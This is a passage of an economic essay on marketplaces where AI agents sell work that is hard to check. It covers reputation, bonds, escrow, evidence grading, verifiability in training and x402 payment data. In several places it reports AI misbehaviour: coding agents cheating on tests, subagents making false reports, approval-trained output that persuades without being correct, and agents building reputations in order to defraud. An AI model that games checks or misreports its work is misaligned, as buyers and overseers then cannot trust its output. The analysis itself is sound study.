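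Refusing to deal with newcomers would remove that escape, but it would also punish people who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick find a compromise in which newcomers "pay their dues": established players sometimes cheat them, and the newcomers put up with it. Taking a new name then costs more than cheating gains. If a share e of players leaves each round, the average payoff is about

1 − e / (2 − e)

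compared with 1 under full cooperation. When 10% leave each round, the loss is about 5%. When 25% leave, it is about 14%. They prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

For the brief, dues could be a low price on the first job at any new address. If later jobs pay 6 and δ is 0.9, the first job can pay at most 2.11. A careful newcomer loses 1.89 on that job and earns it back on later ones. A seller that cheats and changes its name every time gets the low price every time, so it does no better than one that stays honest. But a good seller with only one brief to sell would not enter such a market.

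Entry fees have a similar fault. A fee large enough to stop a rich cheat from buying new names can shut out an honest seller with little money. Bonds exclude poor sellers too, although honest sellers get most of the money back. Friedman and Resnick add that a bond, unlike a fee, needs some authority to decide when a player has misbehaved.

They prefer names that people can get only once. A trusted intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym in each community, and a cryptographic signature lets the intermediary certify the name without learning which one the person uses. A seller could then stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new name. This is harder to arrange for AI agents, because a person can copy an agent and set up several companies. The pseudonym would have to belong to the owner, and someone would have to establish who the owner is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent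 Systems* (2026) lists reputation among the safeguards for agents that deal across organisations, also on the condition that identities persist.

### Paying later or paying for effort

The buyer can wait to see how the work turns out instead of punishing bad work. This suits software whose faults show up quickly in use. If 80% of bad programs and 5% of good ones fail within a month, and the costs are the same as for the brief, holding back payment for that month makes careful work worthwhile for the seller at a price of 4.67, without a bond.

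The brief is a much harder case. With the success rates assumed earlier (60% after good advice, 45% after poor), the price and bond would have to total at least 23.33. A price of 14 and a bond of 9.34 would satisfy both sides in theory, because the buyer pays for a good brief only 60% of the time but uses it either way. On average, the seller would gain 0.66 and the buyer 1.60.

But the seller has to write the brief now and leave its bond in escrow until the result is known. If that takes three years and the bond could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the average gain of 0.66 becomes a loss of 2.82. If the company follows advice to stay out, there is no result to base the payment on.

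The other option is to pay for the seller's effort, regardless of the result. Suppose the buyer covers the seller's computing costs and adds a flat fee of 1. The seller earns 1 whether it spends 4 on careful work or 0.50 on careless work, so it gains nothing from being careless. Even a slight hope of repeat business would then make careful work worthwhile. Replacing the flat fee with a percentage of costs would be a mistake, because the seller would earn more by running pointless searches.

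Some of the tools for metered payment already exist. In the x402 scheme called "upto", the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges according to what it uses. Tomašev and colleagues describe monitoring that reports a seller's use of resources during the work. The buyer would need evidence such as receipts or enclave reports to rule out invented costs, and a cap on the total in case the job runs on. Metering removes the seller's reason to skimp on effort, but the buyer bears the whole cost of hiring an incapable seller, so it is best suited to sellers the buyer has already tried.

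### Requiring better evidence

A company with a product to sell proposes a more elaborate remedy. In June 2026 de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, described a clearing system that bars payment unless the evidence for it reaches a grade the parties agreed on. Both work at Evolutionairy AI, in Toronto. The system has six grades, two of which (witness and receipt) don't rank above or below each other:

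| Grade | What it consists of | What it might be for the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The seller's own statement | "I checked every source" |
| Signed statement | The same, with the seller's digital signature | Proof that the seller made the claim, but not that it is true |
| Witness | A signed statement from an outsider who was present | A reviewer's signed approval |
| Receipt | A signed record from a disinterested system | A trade database's record of a query |
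| Attestation | A report from protected hardware | Confirmation that a citation checker ran on this file |
| Proof | A mathematical proof that a computation was correct | Proof that the profit figure follows from the inputs |

Each evaluator declares which evidence it used, and its verdict gets the grade of the weakest piece. The system ignores verdicts below the agreed minimum grade and doesn't settle the job if no verdicts remain. So if the contract requires a receipt, an evaluator that relies on the seller's assurance that the sources are sound can't release the money.

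Under this grading, a witness statement and a receipt can't be ranked against each other, so a verdict that relies on both counts only as a signed statement. If the contract requires a witness, also consulting a receipt disqualifies the evaluator, even though it has looked at more evidence.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the idea on 180 invented jobs, with nine language models as evaluators. When the models saw only a seller's unsupported report, they approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective jobs, depending on the model. The four models that approved no defective jobs approved only 42–50% of the good ones. In 30 pairs of reports that read the same, one describing good work and the other bad, no model approved the good job more often than the bad one. With the minimum grade in place, no defective job passed with any of the models.

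That result follows from the rule because a self-report falls below the minimum grade. But a seller with only a self-report goes unpaid, however good its work is. In the model, α falls to 0 but β rises to 1, so the check gives such a seller no reason to take care. In a simulation, lowering the required grade for small jobs let 40.7% of jobs through, while 99.9% of the money still needed an attestation or better.

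The rule is still useful, because it gives sellers a reason to collect receipts and stops evaluators from rewarding confident prose. But as with TessPay, strong evidence that a citation checker ran doesn't show that the advice is right. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that an evaluator can reach a wrong verdict on good evidence, and that some subjective jobs need human review. Their full design also includes deposits and penalties, but they leave testing these at scale to future work.

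For a job that none of these contracts can settle, the parties can name human arbitrators or a panel in advance as a last resort and accept that the ruling will be slow and may be wrong.

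## Whether agent markets will drift toward checkable tasks

Arbitrators, audits and bonds all cost money. A company that can get its customer records converted for a few dollars, with none of these safeguards, may stop buying market briefs from strangers. If enough buyers do the same, agents will trade mostly in work that a program can check. That prediction combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

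| Claim | What it would look like | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share: checkable jobs make up a growing part of what agents buy | Data conversions rise from half of all spending to nine-tenths | The category and price of every job over several years |
| Skill: sellers improve mainly at checkable jobs | Agents convert files perfectly, but their briefs are no better than before | Independent experts grade both kinds of work at regular intervals |
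| Rewriting: buyers change a job until a check fits it, and lose part of what they wanted | A "market brief" comes to mean forty tariff rates | A comparison of what buyers needed with what their contracts required |

A growing share of checkable jobs isn't always bad for buyers. If somebody invents a reliable check for legal translations, all those jobs become checkable and buyers lose nothing. It is more worrying if the share grows because contracts are rewritten to require less and less. Sales figures can't show this, because a job can keep the same name after its contract changes.

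### Escrow and cheap work

Escrow is the main reason to expect checkable jobs to gain market share. With the earlier illustrative figures, the buyer and seller could agree on any price from 4.04 to 9.90 for converting the customer records, but could not agree on any price for the brief. If every job went through escrow with checks like these, agents would buy and sell record conversions but not briefs.

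However, many payments bypass escrow. An x402 seller gets the money whether or not anyone checks the work, and bonds or repeat business can make a hard-to-check job worth contracting for. Escrow therefore favours checkable jobs mostly where the parties have no other reason to trust each other.

Even then, checkable tasks may not take a larger share of spending. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect competition to push the price of easily measured work down toward the cost of the computing it uses. Suppose agents buy 1,000 conversions at $10 and ten briefs at $1,000, spending $10,000 on each kind of work. If the price of a conversion then falls to 50 cents and buyers order ten times as many, conversions make up 99.9% of jobs, but their share of spending falls from half to a third.

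Buyers may stop contracting out some checkable jobs. If the buyer's own agent can convert the records for 30 cents, it has little reason to find a seller, agree on terms and fund a contract. Escrow is more useful for jobs that are easy to check but hard to do, such as finding a mathematical proof.

### What training rewards

The claim about skill rests on how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes so many attempts that each score has to be cheap. A program can score 10,000 attempts at a coding problem for very little money. OpenAI estimates that an expert's review of one piece of professional work costs $86, and at that price, scoring 10,000 attempts would cost $860,000.

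Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and that its abilities will have a "jagged edge" because it will be much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will do well, since it determines how much a model can "practice".

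Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving the best ones. One problem it suits is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so the system can try a huge number of them. The method doesn't have to work on other problems, because the people running it only want the answer to this one. Likewise, a buyer with one valuable, checkable problem only needs a method that works on that problem.

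Wei's broader evidence is weaker. He points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If people mostly use tests that are easy to check, the results can't show how fast AI improves at tasks that are hard to check.

OpenAI's GDPval test gives some evidence that models are improving at work that is harder to check. On its tasks, where experts often disagree about quality, GPT-5's work beat a professional's about three times as often as GPT-4o's did. Models may have improved even faster at checkable tasks, but a win rate against professionals can't be compared directly with a pass rate on coding tests.

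Training on checkable tasks can also help with tasks that are hard to check. A model that has learned to search hundreds of web pages for a fact with a known answer can use the same skill to look for a company's competitors. For hard-to-check tasks, developers can also have another model score each attempt against a rubric and train on those scores. This scoring is fast but unreliable.

What the model learns then depends on what the rubric rewards. Most criteria in the research-report rubrics described earlier concerned coverage, so training on them would probably improve coverage more than insight. Human approval can also be a misleading score, because training a model to win approval can lead people to accept more wrong answers. The verifier's law probably applies to whatever the score measures, including how convincing the work sounds. A seller could therefore get more of its work accepted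 on hard-to-check jobs without doing those jobs any better.

### Records built on easy jobs

Sellers also have a reason to choose checkable jobs, which look good on their records. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. This doesn't require dishonesty. With the error rates assumed earlier, a careful seller passes the check on 99% of record conversions but only 75% of briefs. If buyers rank sellers by the share of jobs completed, an excellent analyst who writes briefs will rank below a mediocre one who only converts records.

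Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill. A buyer of briefs could then compare the agents that write them. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest capping the value of jobs that agents with little reputation can take, and scoring how clearly an agent explains its reasoning.

Separate records remove the penalty for taking hard-to-check jobs, but they take a long time to build. A careless seller still passes the check on 45% of its briefs, so a buyer would need the results of about 30 briefs to tell it from a careful one with 95% reliability. Few registered agents are likely to have a record that long. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. In August 2026 it counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback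 records, an average of 1.4 per identity. BNB Smart Chain, which had 62% of the identities, had only one feedback record for every 20 identities.

A seller can also use easy jobs to build a reputation for a later fraud. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that a good reputation brings in larger jobs, which makes a reputable agent more valuable to preserve but also more tempting to exploit. Suppose a seller completes 200 conversions at a profit of $1 each, uses that record to win a $5,000 brief paid in advance, then delivers nonsense and abandons the address. ERC-8004 doesn't necessarily link an identity to a verified person or company, so the seller may lose little more than that identity.

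Buyers who know about this trick will give conversions little weight when they hire someone to write a brief. Easy jobs would then help sellers much less in winning harder ones. Reputation pushes sellers toward checkable work mainly when buyers look at a seller's score without checking what kind of work it came from.

### When the contract shrinks

Rewriting a job can make sense for both sides. In the earlier model, a good brief would create a joint gain of 6, but the poor check prevents the deal. Suppose a table of tariff rates is worth 3 and costs 1 to produce and check. If the company buys the table instead, the joint gain is 2, which is better than no deal. The ledger then records a completed job, but not the further gain of 4 that a trustworthy brief would have brought.

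The loss can be much larger if someone at the company mistakes the table for a brief. A manager who sees "market research: completed" may not know that the contract only asked for tariff rates, and may approve the market entry even though nobody has looked at competitors.

Contract-first decomposition, the method Tomašev and colleagues recommend, requires this kind of rewriting. Their framework does let a buyer assign some pieces to people, so the competitor analysis could go to a human analyst instead of being dropped. But when the agent's part costs $20 and the analyst charges $400, cutting the analyst is an obvious way to save money.

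Narrowing a contract can be useful because it can force the company to decide which products it wants to sell and how much profit would justify the risk. A vague request might never have settled either question. One test of whether the rewriting has done harm is whether the buyer would still choose the narrower job if it could trust the results of both.

### Work that nobody can afford to verify

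Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use a lot of work that they can't afford to verify, which is almost the opposite of a drift toward checkable tasks. Their paper is about the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Its model compares two costs for every task. The first is

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (compute × knowledge)

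A task's difficulty is the amount of information it requires, and knowledge includes public knowledge and a company's private data. Agents take over a task when the cost of using them falls below a person's wage. A simplified version assumes that tasks are spread evenly by difficulty. In that version, if agents can already do the easiest 30% of tasks for less than people charge, doubling the compute raises that share to 60%.

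The other cost is

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The delay matters because whoever vouches for the work stays responsible until its quality becomes clear. A compiler error shows up within milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that a venture capital investment was bad. An experienced expert can foresee some of the problems, which lowers the cost of verification, but may charge much more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with twice the experience charges 2.8 times as much, and verification costs 1.4 times as much even with the savings from foresight.

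A buyer verifies the work only if this cost is within its budget. The two thresholds divide tasks into four regimes. The examples in this table are illustrations, not classifications from the paper.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do it for less than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: converting customer records | Runaway Risk Zone: the market brief |
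| Agents cost more than a person | Human Artisan Zone: fixing a leaking tap | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a business partner for the next twenty years |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen because companies can buy compute much faster than they can train experts.

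The gap can understate the problem it is meant to measure. Suppose agents can do 50% of tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify 60%, and 30% are in both groups. The gap is minus 10 percentage points, yet 20% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, because agents can do them cheaply but people can't afford to verify them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the danger comes from the tasks in this zone.

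Buyers in this model may keep paying for worthless briefs because other people bear part of the loss. In the earlier model, they would lose money and stop. Suppose a consultancy uses agents to write 1,000 briefs for its clients. One in ten contains a serious mistake that costs the client $10,000, so the total harm is $1 million. Reviewing every brief would cost $400,000 and prevent 80% of the harm, or $800,000. If the consultancy had to compensate its clients in full, the reviews would be worth paying for. If it bears only 30% of the losses, reviewing saves it just $240,000, so it sends the briefs out unreviewed.

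A company that relies on a brief itself bears the whole loss if the brief is bad, so it has a stronger reason to check the brief or not buy it. Which way agent markets drift may therefore depend on who bears the loss from bad work, as well as on how hard the work is to check.

Checking could also become more expensive. In the model, people gain the experience to judge work by doing routine work themselves, and lose it without practice. If agents do half of this routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, the stock of experience eventually falls by half, which doubles the cost of verification at constant wages. Simulated practice could make up for this, and better monitoring tools could shorten the delay before mistakes show.

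AI evaluators could make more work appear checkable without making it safer. Almost any buyer can afford a model that approves briefs for a few cents. If that model misses the same errors as the seller, more bad work will pass even as the share of work recorded as verified grows. Records of approved jobs should therefore include the kind of evaluator that approved each one.

Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of compute as given instead of estimating them, so we can't use their model to work out how many tasks are in each zone or how fast the gap will widen. They observe that people could check the output of the first widely adopted AI products, such as chat and short pieces of code, in seconds. This fits the theory, but it doesn't test the prediction that buyers will go on to use work they can't check.

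The formula for verification also fits some tasks badly. If the same expert verifies both jobs, then under the formula a recommendation with a three-year delay is about 158,000 times as expensive to verify as a conversion with a ten-minute delay. In practice, an analyst would give an opinion on the brief today for $400, though it might be wrong. Checking a summary of a 900-page file for omissions involves hardly any delay but a lot of reading, which the formula leaves out.

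### Keeping the work in-house

Hard-to-check work could also leave the market and be done inside firms instead. The economist Oliver Williamson explained why firms exist by comparing the cost of organising work internally with the cost of contracting for it, including negotiation and monitoring. The economist Yoram Barzel emphasised the cost of measuring what the other party delivers. Both arguments suggest that firms will do more work themselves when outside contracts are hard to enforce.

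Tomašev and colleagues apply Williamson's comparison to agents. An agent can do a job itself, give it to a subagent whose abilities it fully knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. For the market brief, the company's agent could run its own research agents and inspect all their searches and notes. In the experiment on open-ended AI research described earlier, such access let the main agent catch its subagents' false reports.

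AI makes it easier for companies to do work in-house than it was with human workers. A company that needs one legal translation a month can't justify employing a translator, but it can run a translation model for an hour. If the buyer and seller can rent the same model at the same price, the seller has to offer something more, such as private data, special tools or an expert's methods.

Doing the work in-house solves only part of the problem. The company's own agents have no payment to gain by passing off bad work, but they can still misunderstand the results or cheat on a test, as coding agents do even when no payment is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues also note that monitoring an agent on high-stakes work can cost so much that using a person is cheaper overall.

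If this prediction is right, jobs on open markets will become more checkable as research and advice move elsewhere. Market records would show this drift even if agents were doing as much research and advice overall as before.

### Selling advice under a known name

People have long paid doctors, mechanics and consultants for services they can't judge, which economists call credence goods. So trade doesn't necessarily end when work is hard to check. Competition can keep such experts honest under the conditions that Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out, although a mechanic who sells unnecessary repairs can still stay in business for years.

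Human experts are also easier to hold responsible than an AI agent known only by an anonymous blockchain address. A patient can usually find the doctor again, and a bad doctor can lose their licence. An AI agent can offer similar assurance if a known company or person is responsible for its work.

Catalini and colleagues predict that sellers will compete on this assurance once failure becomes expensive for them. A software company would then sell a guaranteed result and compensate the buyer if its agent failed. The company would need capital to cover the losses and good data to keep them rare, so Catalini and colleagues think a few large firms may dominate guaranteed work, leaving unguaranteed automation to the open market. Buyers would still order briefs from agents, but only from agents backed by a large company.

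A smaller seller might rely on personal reputation. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) describes agents that serve outside clients on behalf of a particular person, using that person's knowledge and methods. An engineer's agent, for example, might write code for a client and then maintain it as the client's needs change. Li and colleagues point out that a client without expertise may not notice that working code has broken something else, or that a report full of charts uses an inappropriate analysis. They propose a continuing service for which an identifiable person is responsible.

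DelegateEval proposes a way to test platforms that host such agents. It covers eight areas, including delivery quality and continuity of service, but does not yet have a complete dataset or test results. It describes a way to sell hard-to-check work but provides no evidence yet that clients would pay for it.

### What agents buy

Public payment records for x402 don't show whether agent markets are drifting toward checkable tasks. They show who paid, who received the money and how much, but the request and the reply stay off the blockchain. A researcher who finds a five-cent payment therefore can't tell from the record whether it bought a tariff rate or a paragraph of advice. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment can't even be distinguished on the blockchain from other transfers made with the same kind of signed authorization.

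*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains x402 uses, in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

To find out how much of this was real trade, Ling and colleagues traced where the payers' money came from and where it went. They looked mainly at whether it reached anyone outside the payer's own group of linked wallets. Regular timing and identical amounts can expose fake trading elsewhere, but they weren't conclusive here because genuine agents also make regular payments at fixed prices.

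| Kind of payment | Share of payments | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated within a closed group |
| Internal | 63.8% | The payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group, but the group wasn't fully closed |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | The researchers couldn't place the payer and recipient in the same group |

Internal payments can't count as evidence that independent buyers are using the system, though they aren't necessarily fraudulent. A company that manages wallets for many users may fund them all from one account, which makes the wallets look linked.

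The fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, which leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade. Only $187,861, about $670 a day, demonstrably went to services the researchers could name from the main x402 catalogue. The true figure is between the two, and the lower one probably misses some genuine trade because sellers outside the catalogue aren't named in the data.

Inflating the number of payments is cheap. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in blockchain fees, which the facilitators pay, so platforms' own totals need independent checking. x402's claimed total is more than 75 million transactions in 30 days, while Ling and colleagues counted an average of about 20 million per 30 days on the Base and Solana blockchains. x402's figure may refer to a busier month or cover more blockchains, so the two don't necessarily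 conflict, but neither shows how many jobs buyers wanted.

The catalogue isn't a good guide to demand either. Its 25,163 offers on Base had just 811 recipients between them. Of these, 624 had ever been paid and 249 had earned at least $10. Two websites generated 77% of the offers and earned about $2,234 in total. Sorting the catalogue by type of task would mostly show what those two websites list.

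Metered payment also seems to have hardly begun. Only 259 offers in the catalogue used the "upto" scheme described earlier, and 185 of those came from a single address that had never received a payment on Base.

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over a later 30-day period, worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. The payments went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They see this as a market centred on small, repeated purchases of services. The filters they describe remove duplicates and ordinary transfers but don't test whether one operator controls both sides, so some of the sellers may be extra addresses for the same business.

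The two studies don't show that agents are moving to smaller jobs, even though the average payment fell from 32 cents to five. The studies used different lists of facilitators, and more than half the value in the earlier one was fictitious. A few operators could have changed the average by ending a campaign of fake payments. Small payments also aren't evidence of checkable work, because a buyer will rarely pay to check a five-cent purchase, whether it is a tariff rate or a paragraph of advice.

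Experiments can show how agents behave in a market, but not what buyers want. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which Li and colleagues cite, simulates a market of consumer and merchant agents, so its designers decide what is for sale.

The x402 studies don't measure any of the three kinds of drift, because none sorts payments by task or evaluates the work. Escrow records would be more useful for measuring market share. A job on an ERC-8183 contract or a marketplace such as Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol can have a description, a price, an evaluator and a verdict. A researcher could remove jobs in which one operator was both buyer and seller, sort the rest by type, and track the mix over several years. To detect rewriting, the researcher would also have to ask buyers what they wanted before they wrote the contract, and which jobs they kept in-house or gave up on.
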